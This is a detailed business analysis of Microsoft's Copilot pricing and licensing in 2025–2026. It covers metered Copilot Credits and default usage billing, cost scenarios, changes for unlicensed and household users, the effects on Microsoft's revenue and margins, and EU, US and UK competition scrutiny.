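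### What the licence covers and what costs extra

Microsoft divides Copilot's work into "everyday AI", which the licence covers, and "advanced AI", which it charges for by usage. Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice-president, gave summarising a document and turning a meeting transcript into bullet points as examples of everyday work (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*). A more capable model wouldn't change the result of such tasks, so Microsoft can offer them at a fixed price.

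The price page lists four services that cost extra: Cowork, Code, Autopilot and the Work IQ APIs, which let other companies' agents use Work IQ. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) adds parts of Copilot in SharePoint. Office Watch's September article says the most powerful models also cost extra, naming OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable. According to Millward, licence holders can use some other models, including GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5, at no extra charge. An employee who wants the strongest model for a board paper may therefore have to spend credits.

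Microsoft measures this usage in Copilot Credits, which cost 1 cent each. The number of credits a task takes depends on the model, how long it runs, how much material it needs to read and what actions it carries out. Microsoft gives three rough sizes:

| Task | Microsoft's example | Credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A weekly status update from a handful of sources | Up to 300 | Up to $3 |
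| Medium | A briefing document, a spreadsheet and a presentation for a meeting | Up to 700 | Up to $7 |
| Heavy | An analysis of months of product data, with reports | More than 700 | More than $7 |

The medium example closely resembles the sales manager's monthly report, with its workbook, memo and slides. If the manager has Cowork make all three, the firm may pay up to $7 per report, or $84 a year. If the manager makes them one by one with Copilot in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, the licence covers the work. Seven dollars is little compared with the cost of a manager's time if the files are usable, but asking Cowork to redo them would use more credits.

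The price of a document in the Copilot app can depend on which part of the app makes it. A brief written in Chat should fall under the licence, while the same brief from Cowork uses credits. Spataro wrote that moving a request to Cowork when Auto recommends it helps to deliver the outcome "with the right level of investment". Employees decide whether to move the request, but their employer pays for the credits. Employees can see in Copilot how many credits they have used and how many remain.

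Usage-based billing can apply to only part of Home, because Home contains both Chat and Cowork, although Millward reported in an earlier article that Home, Code and Autopilot all follow it. Typing in a document by hand presumably costs nothing extra, whether Chat or Cowork created it.

Use under the flat fee is also limited, though Herskowitz said most people never reach the limits. Those who do get a warning and can either let Auto choose the model at no extra cost or start paying with credits.

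Herskowitz presented the flat fee as an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI, whose $20 licences are cheaper than Microsoft's $30 seat. Microsoft says that 15 everyday tasks covered by its licence could lead to extra charges from those companies. She argued that charging for each everyday task could lead employers to limit which staff can use AI. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to Cowork, which Microsoft meters.

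Customers can sometimes get credits for less than a cent. In November 2025 a pack of 25,000 cost $200 a month, or 0.8 cents a credit, according to Ultima's *Microsoft licensing update November 2025* (2025). The pack saved money only if a firm used more than 20,000 credits a month. Buyers who prepaid for at least 300,000 credits, to use within a year, got 5 to 20 per cent off. Those terms are older than Cowork, so they may no longer apply.

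Customers can work out the price of a credit more easily than they can predict their bill. In late September, Office Watch pointed out that Microsoft had not published how many credits a typical project in Code or a day of Autopilot would use. An agent working in the background could also use credits while nobody is watching it.

### Usage billing on by default

Administrators manage the spending in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. They can set a budget for the whole organisation or for a group, and cap what each person in a group may spend. They can also ask for an alert when spending reaches a certain level. Their settings determine whether an employee who hits a limit sees a warning, a way to request more credits or nothing.

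When Cowork left preview in June 2026, administrators had to set up billing themselves, so a firm that did nothing would not be billed. According to PUPUWEB's summary of Microsoft's notice, people who already had Cowork through the Frontier programme got a grace period, after which they would lose access unless their organisation had arranged to pay. They would keep their old chats and files for when access returned.

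In the autumn Microsoft reversed this default for small firms, so new purchases of Copilot Business now come with usage-based billing switched on. The change began on 19 October for firms that buy directly from Microsoft and on 2 November for those that buy through a reseller, according to the copy of Microsoft's notice in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026). Microsoft sets up the billing account and creates a spending policy with default limits. The policy also covers eligible services that Microsoft adds later.

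The change doesn't affect existing subscriptions, and a firm that already has a spending policy keeps it. A firm pays nothing extra until someone uses a metered service. Administrators can switch off usage billing, but their staff then lose everything that depends on it, including Cowork.

Accounts conflict on whether metered billing is on by default. Millward reported that customers could keep the metered services off until an administrator created a spending policy, and that Microsoft would bill nothing before then. In its notice, however, Microsoft said it would create the policy itself. The notice is more specific, so a new customer should assume that billing is on. Microsoft didn't state the default limits there, so it makes sense to check them on the first day.

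Resellers have had different experiences with usage billing. John Snyder, who runs the reseller Net Friends, told Millward that the new default was "unlikely to be a big deal", because the affected clients already pay for Azure by usage. Chris Regan of B&R Business Solutions said most of his customers still stayed within what their licences cover, but some users he would never have expected to take up AI agents were reaching their quota a week into the month and asking for more. These are two resellers' impressions, but they suggest a few enthusiastic employees can account for much of a firm's usage.

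### What 1,000 employees might cost

The base subscriptions that Copilot is added to have also become more expensive. Under price rises Microsoft announced in December 2025 for July 2026, Business Standard went from $12.50 to $14 per user per month, E3 from $36 to $39 and E5 from $57 to $60, while Business Premium stayed at $22. In *Microsoft Launches Cheaper Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, AI Add-On for Small Organizations*, Office Watch warned at the time that Copilot's cost should be judged together with these increases, and noted that even at $18 the add-on often costs more than the business plan it is added to.

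A company with 1,000 employees on E3 and Copilot seats for 400 of them would pay $144,000 a year for the seats (400 × $30 × 12) and $468,000 for E3. The July price rise accounts for $36,000 of the E3 cost. These are list prices, and large customers often negotiate lower ones.

Usage comes on top, and there is no typical figure for it yet. The two scenarios below are assumptions, based on Microsoft's task sizes:

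- Light usage: 100 people each give Cowork four light tasks a month, at 200 credits a task.
- Heavy usage: 200 people each give it 20 medium tasks a month at 600 credits and two heavy ones at 1,500.

| Yearly cost | No metered usage | Light usage | Heavy usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Copilot seats | $144,000 | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| Copilot Credits | $0 | $9,600 | $360,000 |
| Copilot total | $144,000 | $153,600 | $504,000 |
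| With E3 for 1,000 people | $612,000 | $621,600 | $972,000 |

With light usage, the credits hardly matter. The company would save more by cancelling 30 unused Copilot seats, which cost $10,800 a year. With heavy usage, the credits cost two and a half times as much as the seats. For the same $360,000, the company could buy seats for all 1,000 employees.

A seat's monthly fee equals the price of 3,000 credits. An employee can use that many on ten light tasks at the top of Microsoft's range, or on just over four medium ones. Someone who uses Cowork for one three-file job a week could therefore cost the company about as much in credits as in licence fees.

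Caps control this spending but inconvenience users. If the company limited each of the 200 heavy users to $40 a month, it would cut its yearly spending on credits from $360,000 to $96,000. But each of them wants to use $150 of credits a month, so they would reach the cap after about eight days, much like Regan's clients. The company would then have to decide whether their extra work was worth paying for, even though the time Cowork saves them is hard to measure.

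### What happened to workers without a licence

In that example, 600 employees have Microsoft 365 but no Copilot seat. The Copilot features available to such workers have changed several times since Microsoft gave them the free chat pane in September 2025.

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) promised to give unlicensed workers Agent Mode in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, as well as the separate agents that made Office files in chat. Both would use the web and any files the person pointed to, but wouldn't search the company's emails, meetings or documents. Microsoft planned to roll them out from early January to late March 2026.

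In January Microsoft updated Outlook but gave no news of Agent Mode. On 11 March it said that Agent Mode was starting to reach unlicensed users of Word and Excel. Within a week it told large customers that unlicensed users would lose Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.

The withdrawal applied only to organisations with more than 2,000 users. Microsoft told them it was reserving the full experience in these apps, "with advanced reasoning and model choice", for people with a paid licence, according to the notice reproduced in *Copilot Chat behavior changes for Microsoft 365 users coming April 15, 2026* (kurtsh, 2026). Staff without a paid licence would keep Copilot in Outlook, as well as chat and file-creating agents in the Copilot app.

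Smaller organisations got a different notice, which cloudscout.one's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2026) reproduces. Their unlicensed workers would keep Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, including advanced reasoning, but under "standard access", which means the service may be slower or unavailable at busy times. Microsoft says it won't interrupt a task already under way. Workers might also see messages in the apps about the paid licence.

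So the 600 employees in the example would keep limited help inside Word and Excel, because their company has only 1,000 users. At a company with 2,500 users, someone with the same Microsoft 365 subscription would have no Copilot in Word.

Both notices gave the date as 15 April 2026, and Purdue IT's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users* told Purdue University users the same. But on 16 April Microsoft moved the withdrawal to 16 May, according to Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Changes on May 16, 2026* (2026). Menard's organisation is too small to have received the notice about the withdrawal, so the later date is less certain than the withdrawal itself.

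Microsoft explained the change badly. Alexander Golev, who advises companies on Microsoft licensing, checked seven of its public pages about Copilot on 29 March. None of them mentioned the 2,000-user threshold or the April date, he wrote in *Microsoft Is Removing Copilot Chat From Office Apps for Its Enterprise Customers* (2026). When the research firm Directions on Microsoft asked about the plan, a spokesperson called a support article "the source of truth", but that article didn't mention the restrictions either. A company that relied on Microsoft's website that month could have bought the wrong number of seats.

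The new names didn't make the licensing clearer. Workers without a licence have "Copilot Chat (Basic)" at large organisations and "M365 Copilot (Basic)" at smaller ones, while people with a licence have "M365 Copilot (Premium)". The label appears under a person's name at the bottom of the Copilot home page, according to Microsoft's *What Copilot license do I have*. Checking it is the quickest way for an employee to find out whether Copilot should appear in Word.

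Microsoft said it made the change to ensure a high-quality experience. Golev thought it more likely that the company wanted to sell more licences. Microsoft had about 450 million business users and 15 million paid Copilot seats, so it was paying for the computing behind a free assistant that roughly 435 million people could use. Jack Gold, an industry analyst, also pointed to computing costs and a wish to "maximize revenues". Computing costs alone don't explain why smaller organisations kept the feature, since their requests use computing power too. Large employers may be more likely to buy seats if they lose it. Golev calculated that seats for everyone at an employer with 10,000 staff would cost $3.6 million a year.

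If Microsoft gives unlicensed workers at large organisations the new editor, they will recover much of what they lost in the spring, but in a different app. Otherwise, they will still have to draft documents in the Copilot app and finish them in Word without help.

### Household plans and the Australian case

Home subscribers pay for Copilot as part of their Microsoft 365 plan. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in the United States and raised each price by $3 a month, to $9.99 and $12.99. Premium, which has higher limits, followed in October 2025 at $19.99, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

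Microsoft measures use on these plans in AI credits, a different unit from the Copilot Credits that businesses buy. The owner of a Family plan gets 60 AI credits a month for Copilot in the Office apps, and each request uses about one. Up to five other people can share the plan's apps and storage, but only the owner can use Copilot in the desktop apps.

Microsoft plans to change this. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (2026) reported that Microsoft emailed subscribers in October 2026 to say that everyone on a Family or Premium plan would get Copilot and that the household would share one allowance. The owner will be able to manage children's access. Microsoft did not give the size of the allowance or a starting date. If the allowance stayed at 60 credits, an even split among six people would give them ten each, so the owner could end up with much less than today.

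The same email announced a cut in storage for the whole plan, from 6 TB to 2 TB. The cut applies to existing subscribers from their first renewal on or after 2 May 2027. A family that stores a lot of photographs and rarely uses Copilot will probably be worse off.

Herrera reported that individuals, like companies, would pay by usage for the app's most autonomous features. Subscribers to Premium and to another plan called Pro will be able to buy extra Copilot access.

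On 27 October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), Australia's consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in the Federal Court over how it had told households about the earlier price rise. The ACCC alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers when it added Copilot to their plans. The yearly price of Personal had risen 45 per cent, from A$109 to A$159, and that of Family 29 per cent, from A$139 to A$179.

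The case concerned what Microsoft told people, because companies are generally free to raise their prices. According to the ACCC, Microsoft's emails and a blog post told subscribers with automatic renewal that they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. But Microsoft also offered "Classic" versions of both plans, which had the existing features without Copilot at the old price. The regulator said subscribers could discover this option only by starting to cancel and continuing until the offer appeared.

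Early the next month, Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers for not being clearer about the Classic plans. It offered to refund the difference in price to people who switched to one. That was worth A$50 a year to a Personal subscriber who had no use for Copilot.

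## Does the change strengthen or weaken Microsoft's Office business?

Microsoft's Office business is growing, mainly because companies pay more per employee rather than because many more employees have subscriptions. The accounts can't yet show any effect of Office in Copilot, because the latest results cover the quarter to 30 September 2026, which ended seven weeks before the general release. The next results, due in late January, will include only about six weeks after the release.

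The direct effect on revenue will probably be small at first, because a company pays the same for a Copilot seat whether its staff edit documents in Word or in the Copilot app. The new editor matters to Microsoft's income if it leads more companies to buy seats or employees to hand more work to Cowork, or if it makes customers less dependent on Office.

### Revenue, subscriptions and Copilot seats

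Revenue from Microsoft 365 cloud subscriptions for organisations rose 17 per cent from a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Without an accounting benefit that had raised the previous year's figure, the increase was 18 per cent. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors on 28 October that paid seats grew by only 5 per cent, according to the transcript *Microsoft Corporation* (2026). Revenue per seat therefore rose by about 12 per cent (1.18 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.12).

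Not all of that came from Office. In September Microsoft moved GitHub's cloud services and Security Copilot into the same line of its accounts, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*. Hood said GitHub Copilot, the assistant for programmers, was the main reason the line beat expectations. Microsoft had also raised the list price of E3 by 8 per cent in July. The 12 per cent is therefore a poor measure of what customers spend on AI help with documents.

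Sales of E3 and of products sold outside the suites were weaker than Microsoft had expected. Hood blamed sales execution, as the company tried to balance these familiar products with newer ones such as Copilot and E7. Seat growth had already been slowing, from 8 per cent in the quarter to September 2024 to 6 per cent a year later, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Most of the recent growth came from small firms and frontline workers, such as shop and warehouse staff, who tend to have cheaper plans.

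Copilot seats have grown much faster. Microsoft first published a figure for them in January 2026. The figure excluded household subscribers and people who use Copilot Chat without a licence (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*).

| Results published | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Paid Copilot seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 446 million | Not given | Unknown |
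| January 2026 | Over 450 million | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | About 457 million (estimate) | Over 20 million | About 4.4% |
| July 2026 | About 463 million (estimate) | Over 30 million | About 6.5% |
| October 2026 | About 470 million (estimate) | Not given | Unknown |

The seat totals for October 2025 and January 2026 come from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026), and the Copilot figures for April and July come from Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. The latest seat total comes from Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026). It is consistent with Microsoft's 5 per cent growth rate, since 446 million plus 5 per cent is 468 million. The April and July seat totals are estimates based on an even rise between January and October.

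The July share is then 6.5 per cent (30 million divided by 463 million), about twice the January share. But more than nine in ten Microsoft 365 business seats still had no paid Copilot licence almost three years after the product went on sale.

In October an analyst asked whether Microsoft had given a new Copilot figure, and Hood confirmed that it hadn't. The company had added about 10 million seats in the quarter to June. Its silence may mean that growth slowed in the next quarter, since it would have had good reason to announce a similar gain. But this isn't strong evidence, because Microsoft had also gone more than two years without publishing any figure.

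Microsoft doesn't disclose what customers pay for Copilot after discounts, its profit per seat or how many people use Office in Copilot. At the list price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3 per cent of the company's $331 billion revenue in the year to June. The real figure is probably lower, since small firms pay less and large ones negotiate. In September Microsoft promised to publish quarterly revenue for its Microsoft 365 cloud business, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting*. But that business combines Word, Excel and PowerPoint with email, Teams and now GitHub, so the revenue figure won't show how Office alone is doing.

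### Customers that Microsoft already has

Microsoft can sell Copilot to companies that already have a Microsoft contract, a Microsoft account manager and an IT department that knows its products. A start-up with a better assistant must first pass each company's purchasing and security checks.

Some of the resulting sales are large. On its July call with investors, Microsoft (2026) said NHS England was rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff and EY had deployed the E7 suite to 400,000. In October it said Volkswagen planned to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. Hundreds of large customers had bought E7 by July and thousands by October, and Hood said the suite had reached "millions of paid seats".

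Microsoft says companies now less often buy seats that their employees hardly use. In July it reported that customers now took days rather than months to reach what it calls high usage, meaning that more than 80 per cent of users are active in a month. That is a low threshold, because someone who asks Copilot one question a month presumably counts as active. Microsoft also said average weekly engagement was level with Outlook and Teams, but did not explain how it measured engagement.

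Existing contracts alone don't explain the recent growth, because Microsoft had the same contracts in 2024 and 2025, when Copilot sold slowly. The number of seats doubled in the first half of 2026, after better models and agentic editing had made the assistant more useful inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. That is encouraging for the Office business as a whole. But Copilot's best sales came before Microsoft put an Office editor in the Copilot app, so the new editor can't have caused them.

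Microsoft also has an advantage because customers keep their emails, meetings and files in Microsoft 365. On the October call, Nadella described this store of information as "one of the most important databases for any enterprise". If an assistant can use it, employees don't need to explain who the client is or what was decided at the last meeting.

But a rival can benefit from that data without moving it. It only needs the customer's permission to read the data, and Microsoft itself sells other companies' agents access to it through the Work IQ APIs. If an employee used a rival's agent this way, Microsoft would earn a fee for the data, while the rival would gain a regular user. Nadella said nearly 60,000 customers were using Work IQ and two related products, a quarter more than three months earlier. The other two products serve databases and software developers, so the total is a poor measure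 of how many companies rely on Work IQ for documents.

Familiar file formats help Microsoft in a more limited way. Law firms get Word files from their clients and accountants get Excel workbooks, so both need software that opens them reliably. This matters most for old and complicated files, such as workbooks with macros, which may need desktop Excel. The formats therefore help the separate Office apps more than the new editor.

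Microsoft's consumer business tests whether people will pay more for Office with Copilot included. Its subscription revenue grew 8 per cent year on year in the quarter to December 2024, just before Microsoft added Copilot and raised prices, and 26 per cent in the quarter to September 2025. The number of subscriptions still grew by 7 per cent in the year to June 2026, so customers didn't leave in large numbers.

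But the experiment overstates Copilot's appeal. Subscribers got it automatically, and many may have paid more just to keep Word and their storage. Australia's regulator alleged that Microsoft hadn't properly told subscribers there about the cheaper plan without Copilot. A price rise also lifts the growth rate only once. By September 2026 growth in consumer revenue had fallen to 17 per cent, and Microsoft expected it to drop to the low teens the next quarter.

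### Office behind a chat box

If people ask Copilot for a budget and get a finished workbook, they may come to value the assistant and see Excel as a way to display the result. Nadella told analysts in July that Office had historically been "much more narrower" than Copilot. He was describing the potential size of Copilot's market, but the comparison also suggests that Copilot is the product he expects customers to pay for.

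Some prices already suggest this. A bundle of Copilot Business, the Office apps, email and storage costs a small firm only $2.50 a month more than Copilot Business alone at its normal price. The bundle price may be temporary, so it is weak evidence of a long-term plan.

The change threatens Microsoft less than it would a company that sold only a word processor, because Microsoft owns both Office and Copilot. It can earn less from Excel and still make more overall if Copilot's revenue grows enough. But the change could also make it easier for customers to buy the two products from different companies. Employers may look for a cheaper program if they see Excel as a way to display AI-made workbooks, or for a better assistant if they think the assistant is the valuable part.

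OpenAI and Anthropic already sell assistants that make Office files. But an employer that replaced Microsoft 365 completely would also need new software for email, meetings, storage and security. Over the next few years, it is more likely to keep Microsoft 365 and buy the AI elsewhere. Microsoft would then keep $39 a month for each E3 user but lose the $30 for Copilot and any income from Cowork.

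Microsoft's accounts show no sign that rivals are taking Microsoft 365 customers, since the number of seats is still rising. But a problem would be slow to show up in seat numbers, because the commercial contracts on Microsoft's books, including those for Azure, last 2.3 years on average. A company that decided this autumn to replace Office might keep paying for it well into 2028. A problem would probably show up sooner in sales of new Copilot seats, but Microsoft has stopped reporting those for now.

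### Free editors

Companies have long been able to replace Word, Excel and PowerPoint with free software. LibreOffice, the best known free suite, can open and save files in Microsoft's formats. Microsoft also lets anyone with a free account use basic versions of its own apps in a browser.

Free editors have improved, but they don't always reproduce complicated documents exactly, and Excel macros often need changes to run in them. An employee who spends all day in spreadsheets may also miss some Excel functions or keyboard shortcuts.

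AI could reduce each of these obstacles. If an assistant does most of the drafting and formatting, an employee may need editing software only to read the result and change a few words, which free programs do well. AI models are also good at writing code, so a company could ask one to rewrite its old macros for another program. The company would still have to test every macro, but the job might take weeks instead of years.

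A few public bodies have switched from Office without waiting for that. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein said in late 2025 that it had moved almost 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026. But the state also wanted to depend less on American technology companies, which matters less to most private firms. The change took years, and the state had to replace Microsoft's email as well.

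Household customers can switch more easily because they have no IT department and few macros. They could have moved to a free editor when Microsoft raised its prices, yet the number of subscriptions grew. Storage and habit may explain some of that growth, but it still suggests that a free alternative isn't enough to make people leave, even when the paid product becomes much more expensive.

Moving the editor into Copilot could help Microsoft's Office business, because the assistant can read a customer's files. LibreOffice can't easily match that by itself, but a rival assistant that included a free editor and had permission to read the same files could come much closer.

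### The cost of running the models

An extra user of desktop Excel costs Microsoft very little because the work happens on the customer's computer. Copilot users pay a flat fee, so each extra request reduces Microsoft's profit on that user.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. Across Microsoft's cloud businesses, it fell from 71 per cent in the September 2024 quarter to 65 per cent in the June 2026 quarter, according to the company's results, including its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. It was 66 per cent in the latest quarter. Hood attributed the fall mainly to the rapid growth of Azure, which has a lower margin than Microsoft's other cloud products, so most of it isn't due to Office.

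Better evidence comes from the old division that contained Microsoft 365, LinkedIn and the Dynamics business software. In July Hood said its gross margin had decreased "slightly" as people used Copilot more. But its operating margin, which also takes account of spending on research, sales and administration, rose to 58 per cent, so the division as a whole was becoming more profitable. Microsoft abolished the division in its September reorganisation and now reports Microsoft 365 together with Azure, which will make Copilot's effect on margins harder to follow.

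Microsoft is also cutting the cost of each request. It said in July that its data centres could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year, and in October that this capacity had grown another 50 per cent in a single quarter. Part of the saving comes from Microsoft's own models. Microsoft says a small model called MAI-Code-1-Flash performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks, at much lower cost. In PowerPoint, another of its models cut processor costs by up to 84 per cent.

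Microsoft can make these savings most easily when it chooses the model, and Nadella said 90 per cent of Copilot queries used Auto, the setting that lets it do so. But Microsoft is also encouraging people to ask for longer and more difficult work, which could erase the savings, so it charges separately for Cowork.

### What happens when usage replaces seats

Microsoft has always earned more from Office when its customers hired more office staff. If AI agents let a company do the same work with fewer people, it will need fewer Office licences. Microsoft's own workforce shrank 2 per cent in the year to June while its revenue grew 18 per cent, although a voluntary retirement scheme and job cuts at Xbox may explain much of the fall in staff.

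Microsoft hopes that payments for AI work will more than make up for any lost seats. The company in the earlier pricing example has 1,000 employees on E3 at $39 a month and Copilot seats for 400 of them at $30. Suppose it cuts both its staff and its Copilot seats by 10 per cent. Suppose also that Microsoft spends 20 cents to provide each dollar of subscriptions and 50 cents for each dollar of metered AI work. Microsoft doesn't publish either cost.

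| Yearly figures for Microsoft | Before the cuts | After, with no metered work | After, with enough to restore revenue | After, with enough to restore gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 seats | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Copilot seats | 400 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Revenue from seats | $612,000 | $550,800 | $550,800 | $550,800 |
| Revenue from credits | $0 | $0 | $61,200 | $97,920 |
| Total revenue | $612,000 | $550,800 | $612,000 | $648,720 |
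| Cost of providing the service | $122,400 | $110,160 | $140,760 | $159,120 |
| Gross profit | $489,600 | $440,640 | $471,240 | $489,600 |

To restore its revenue, Microsoft needs about $14 of credits a month from each of the 360 remaining Copilot users. At Microsoft's prices, two medium-sized Cowork tasks would cover that. But metered work costs more to provide, so restoring the profit takes about $23 a month from each user, or a little over three such tasks. Someone who regularly prepares reports could plausibly run that many.

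If the company made a larger cut, of 30 per cent of its staff, Microsoft would need about $87 a month from each of the 280 remaining Copilot users to restore its profit, equivalent to more than 12 medium tasks per user. Microsoft can easily make up for a gradual fall in office jobs, but a steep one would make it depend on a small group of very heavy users.

If nobody loses their job, the credits are extra income for Microsoft. Companies may also pay for them from a different budget. Nadella said in October that IT departments usually pay for subscriptions, while the departments that benefit from an agent's work can pay for its usage. A sales department might spend money on Cowork that the IT department would never have spent on Office.

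A customer that pays per task can also compare prices more easily. Few companies know what Excel costs them for each budget they prepare, but a department that pays $7 for each set of reports can check whether another agent would do it for $4. Microsoft would then have to compete for each kind of task, instead of once a year when a subscription comes up for renewal.

The best evidence that the switch can work comes from GitHub. Growing use of GitHub Copilot had been reducing Microsoft's margins, but they began to improve after usage-based billing started in June 2026. By October, customers were using more than twice as many credits on GitHub's AI agents as in June.

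Office workers may not move to pay-as-you-go pricing as quickly as developers. Hood told investors that the move would be slower outside programming, and Nadella said developers were already used to paying this way. The number of Copilot customers using credits rose by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to September, but from a low level, because Microsoft started charging for Cowork only in July. The company didn't say how much those customers spent.

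Small firms will provide an early test of usage billing. Microsoft postponed switching it on by default for new Copilot Business customers until 1 December, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). The default limit is 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month, and resellers can set it to zero. With the default limit, an employee with a $21 seat could cost their employer up to $61 a month. If the first bills surprise many firms and they turn the billing off, Microsoft will have less reason to count on this income.

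### Competition law and the bundle

Several of Microsoft's advantages depend on its freedom to sell products together and to decide how well other companies' software works with them. Authorities in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom are examining that freedom, but so far they have done more about Teams and cloud computing than about Copilot.

The EU case began in 2020 with a complaint from Slack, a workplace chat company that competes with Teams. The European Commission was concerned that Microsoft had given Teams an unfair advantage by including it with Office. In September 2025 the Commission made promises from Microsoft legally binding. Microsoft must offer versions of its Office suites without Teams at a lower price, let customers move their Teams data to other services, and make its products work better with Teams' competitors. Those competitors can also embed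 the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint in their own products. Most of the promises last seven years, but those on compatibility and moving data last ten.

These commitments don't require Microsoft to separate Copilot from Office, but a similar order for Copilot could require Microsoft to sell a cheaper version of a suite without the assistant, or to let another company's assistant open Word beside its own conversation, much as Office in Copilot does. Most large companies can already buy Microsoft 365 without Copilot, so access for rival assistants would probably matter more to them than another set of prices.

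In a separate case, the Commission reached a preliminary view in June 2026 that Azure should come under its strictest rules for large technology platforms, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026). The Commission expected to decide by the end of the year. That case covers cloud infrastructure, not Office or Copilot.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC had sent some of Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information. The demands included questions about how Microsoft bundles AI and security software with Windows and Office, so the inquiry very probably extends to Copilot. The FTC conducts such inquiries largely in private, and as of that report it hadn't accused Microsoft of breaking the law.

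The British inquiry covers Copilot most clearly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. In its launch statement the CMA listed Windows, Word, Excel, Teams "and increasingly Copilot" among the products that British organisations use every day, and put the number of commercial users at more than 15 million. It wanted to know whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility made it harder for customers to choose other suppliers.

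On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation for companies with a powerful position in a digital market. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the regulator pointed to barriers to switching and was also looking at the position of Copilot's rivals. The proposal covers products used by more than a million businesses and public bodies, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026).

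The designation would allow the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* describes as legal obligations written for the particular company. Designation alone wouldn't change any product or price. The CMA has listed AI features among the subjects it may take up next, along with compatibility, cloud licensing and security software, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

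A rule on compatibility could matter more for Office in Copilot than one on bundling. If rival assistants could use a customer's Microsoft files and permissions as easily as Copilot does, Microsoft would lose part of the advantage it gets from holding the data, but it would keep its contracts, sales force and editor.

The CMA published responses to its proposal on 2 December. It must decide on the designation by 13 February 2027, according to its timetable in *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). Any requirement affecting Copilot would come after that.
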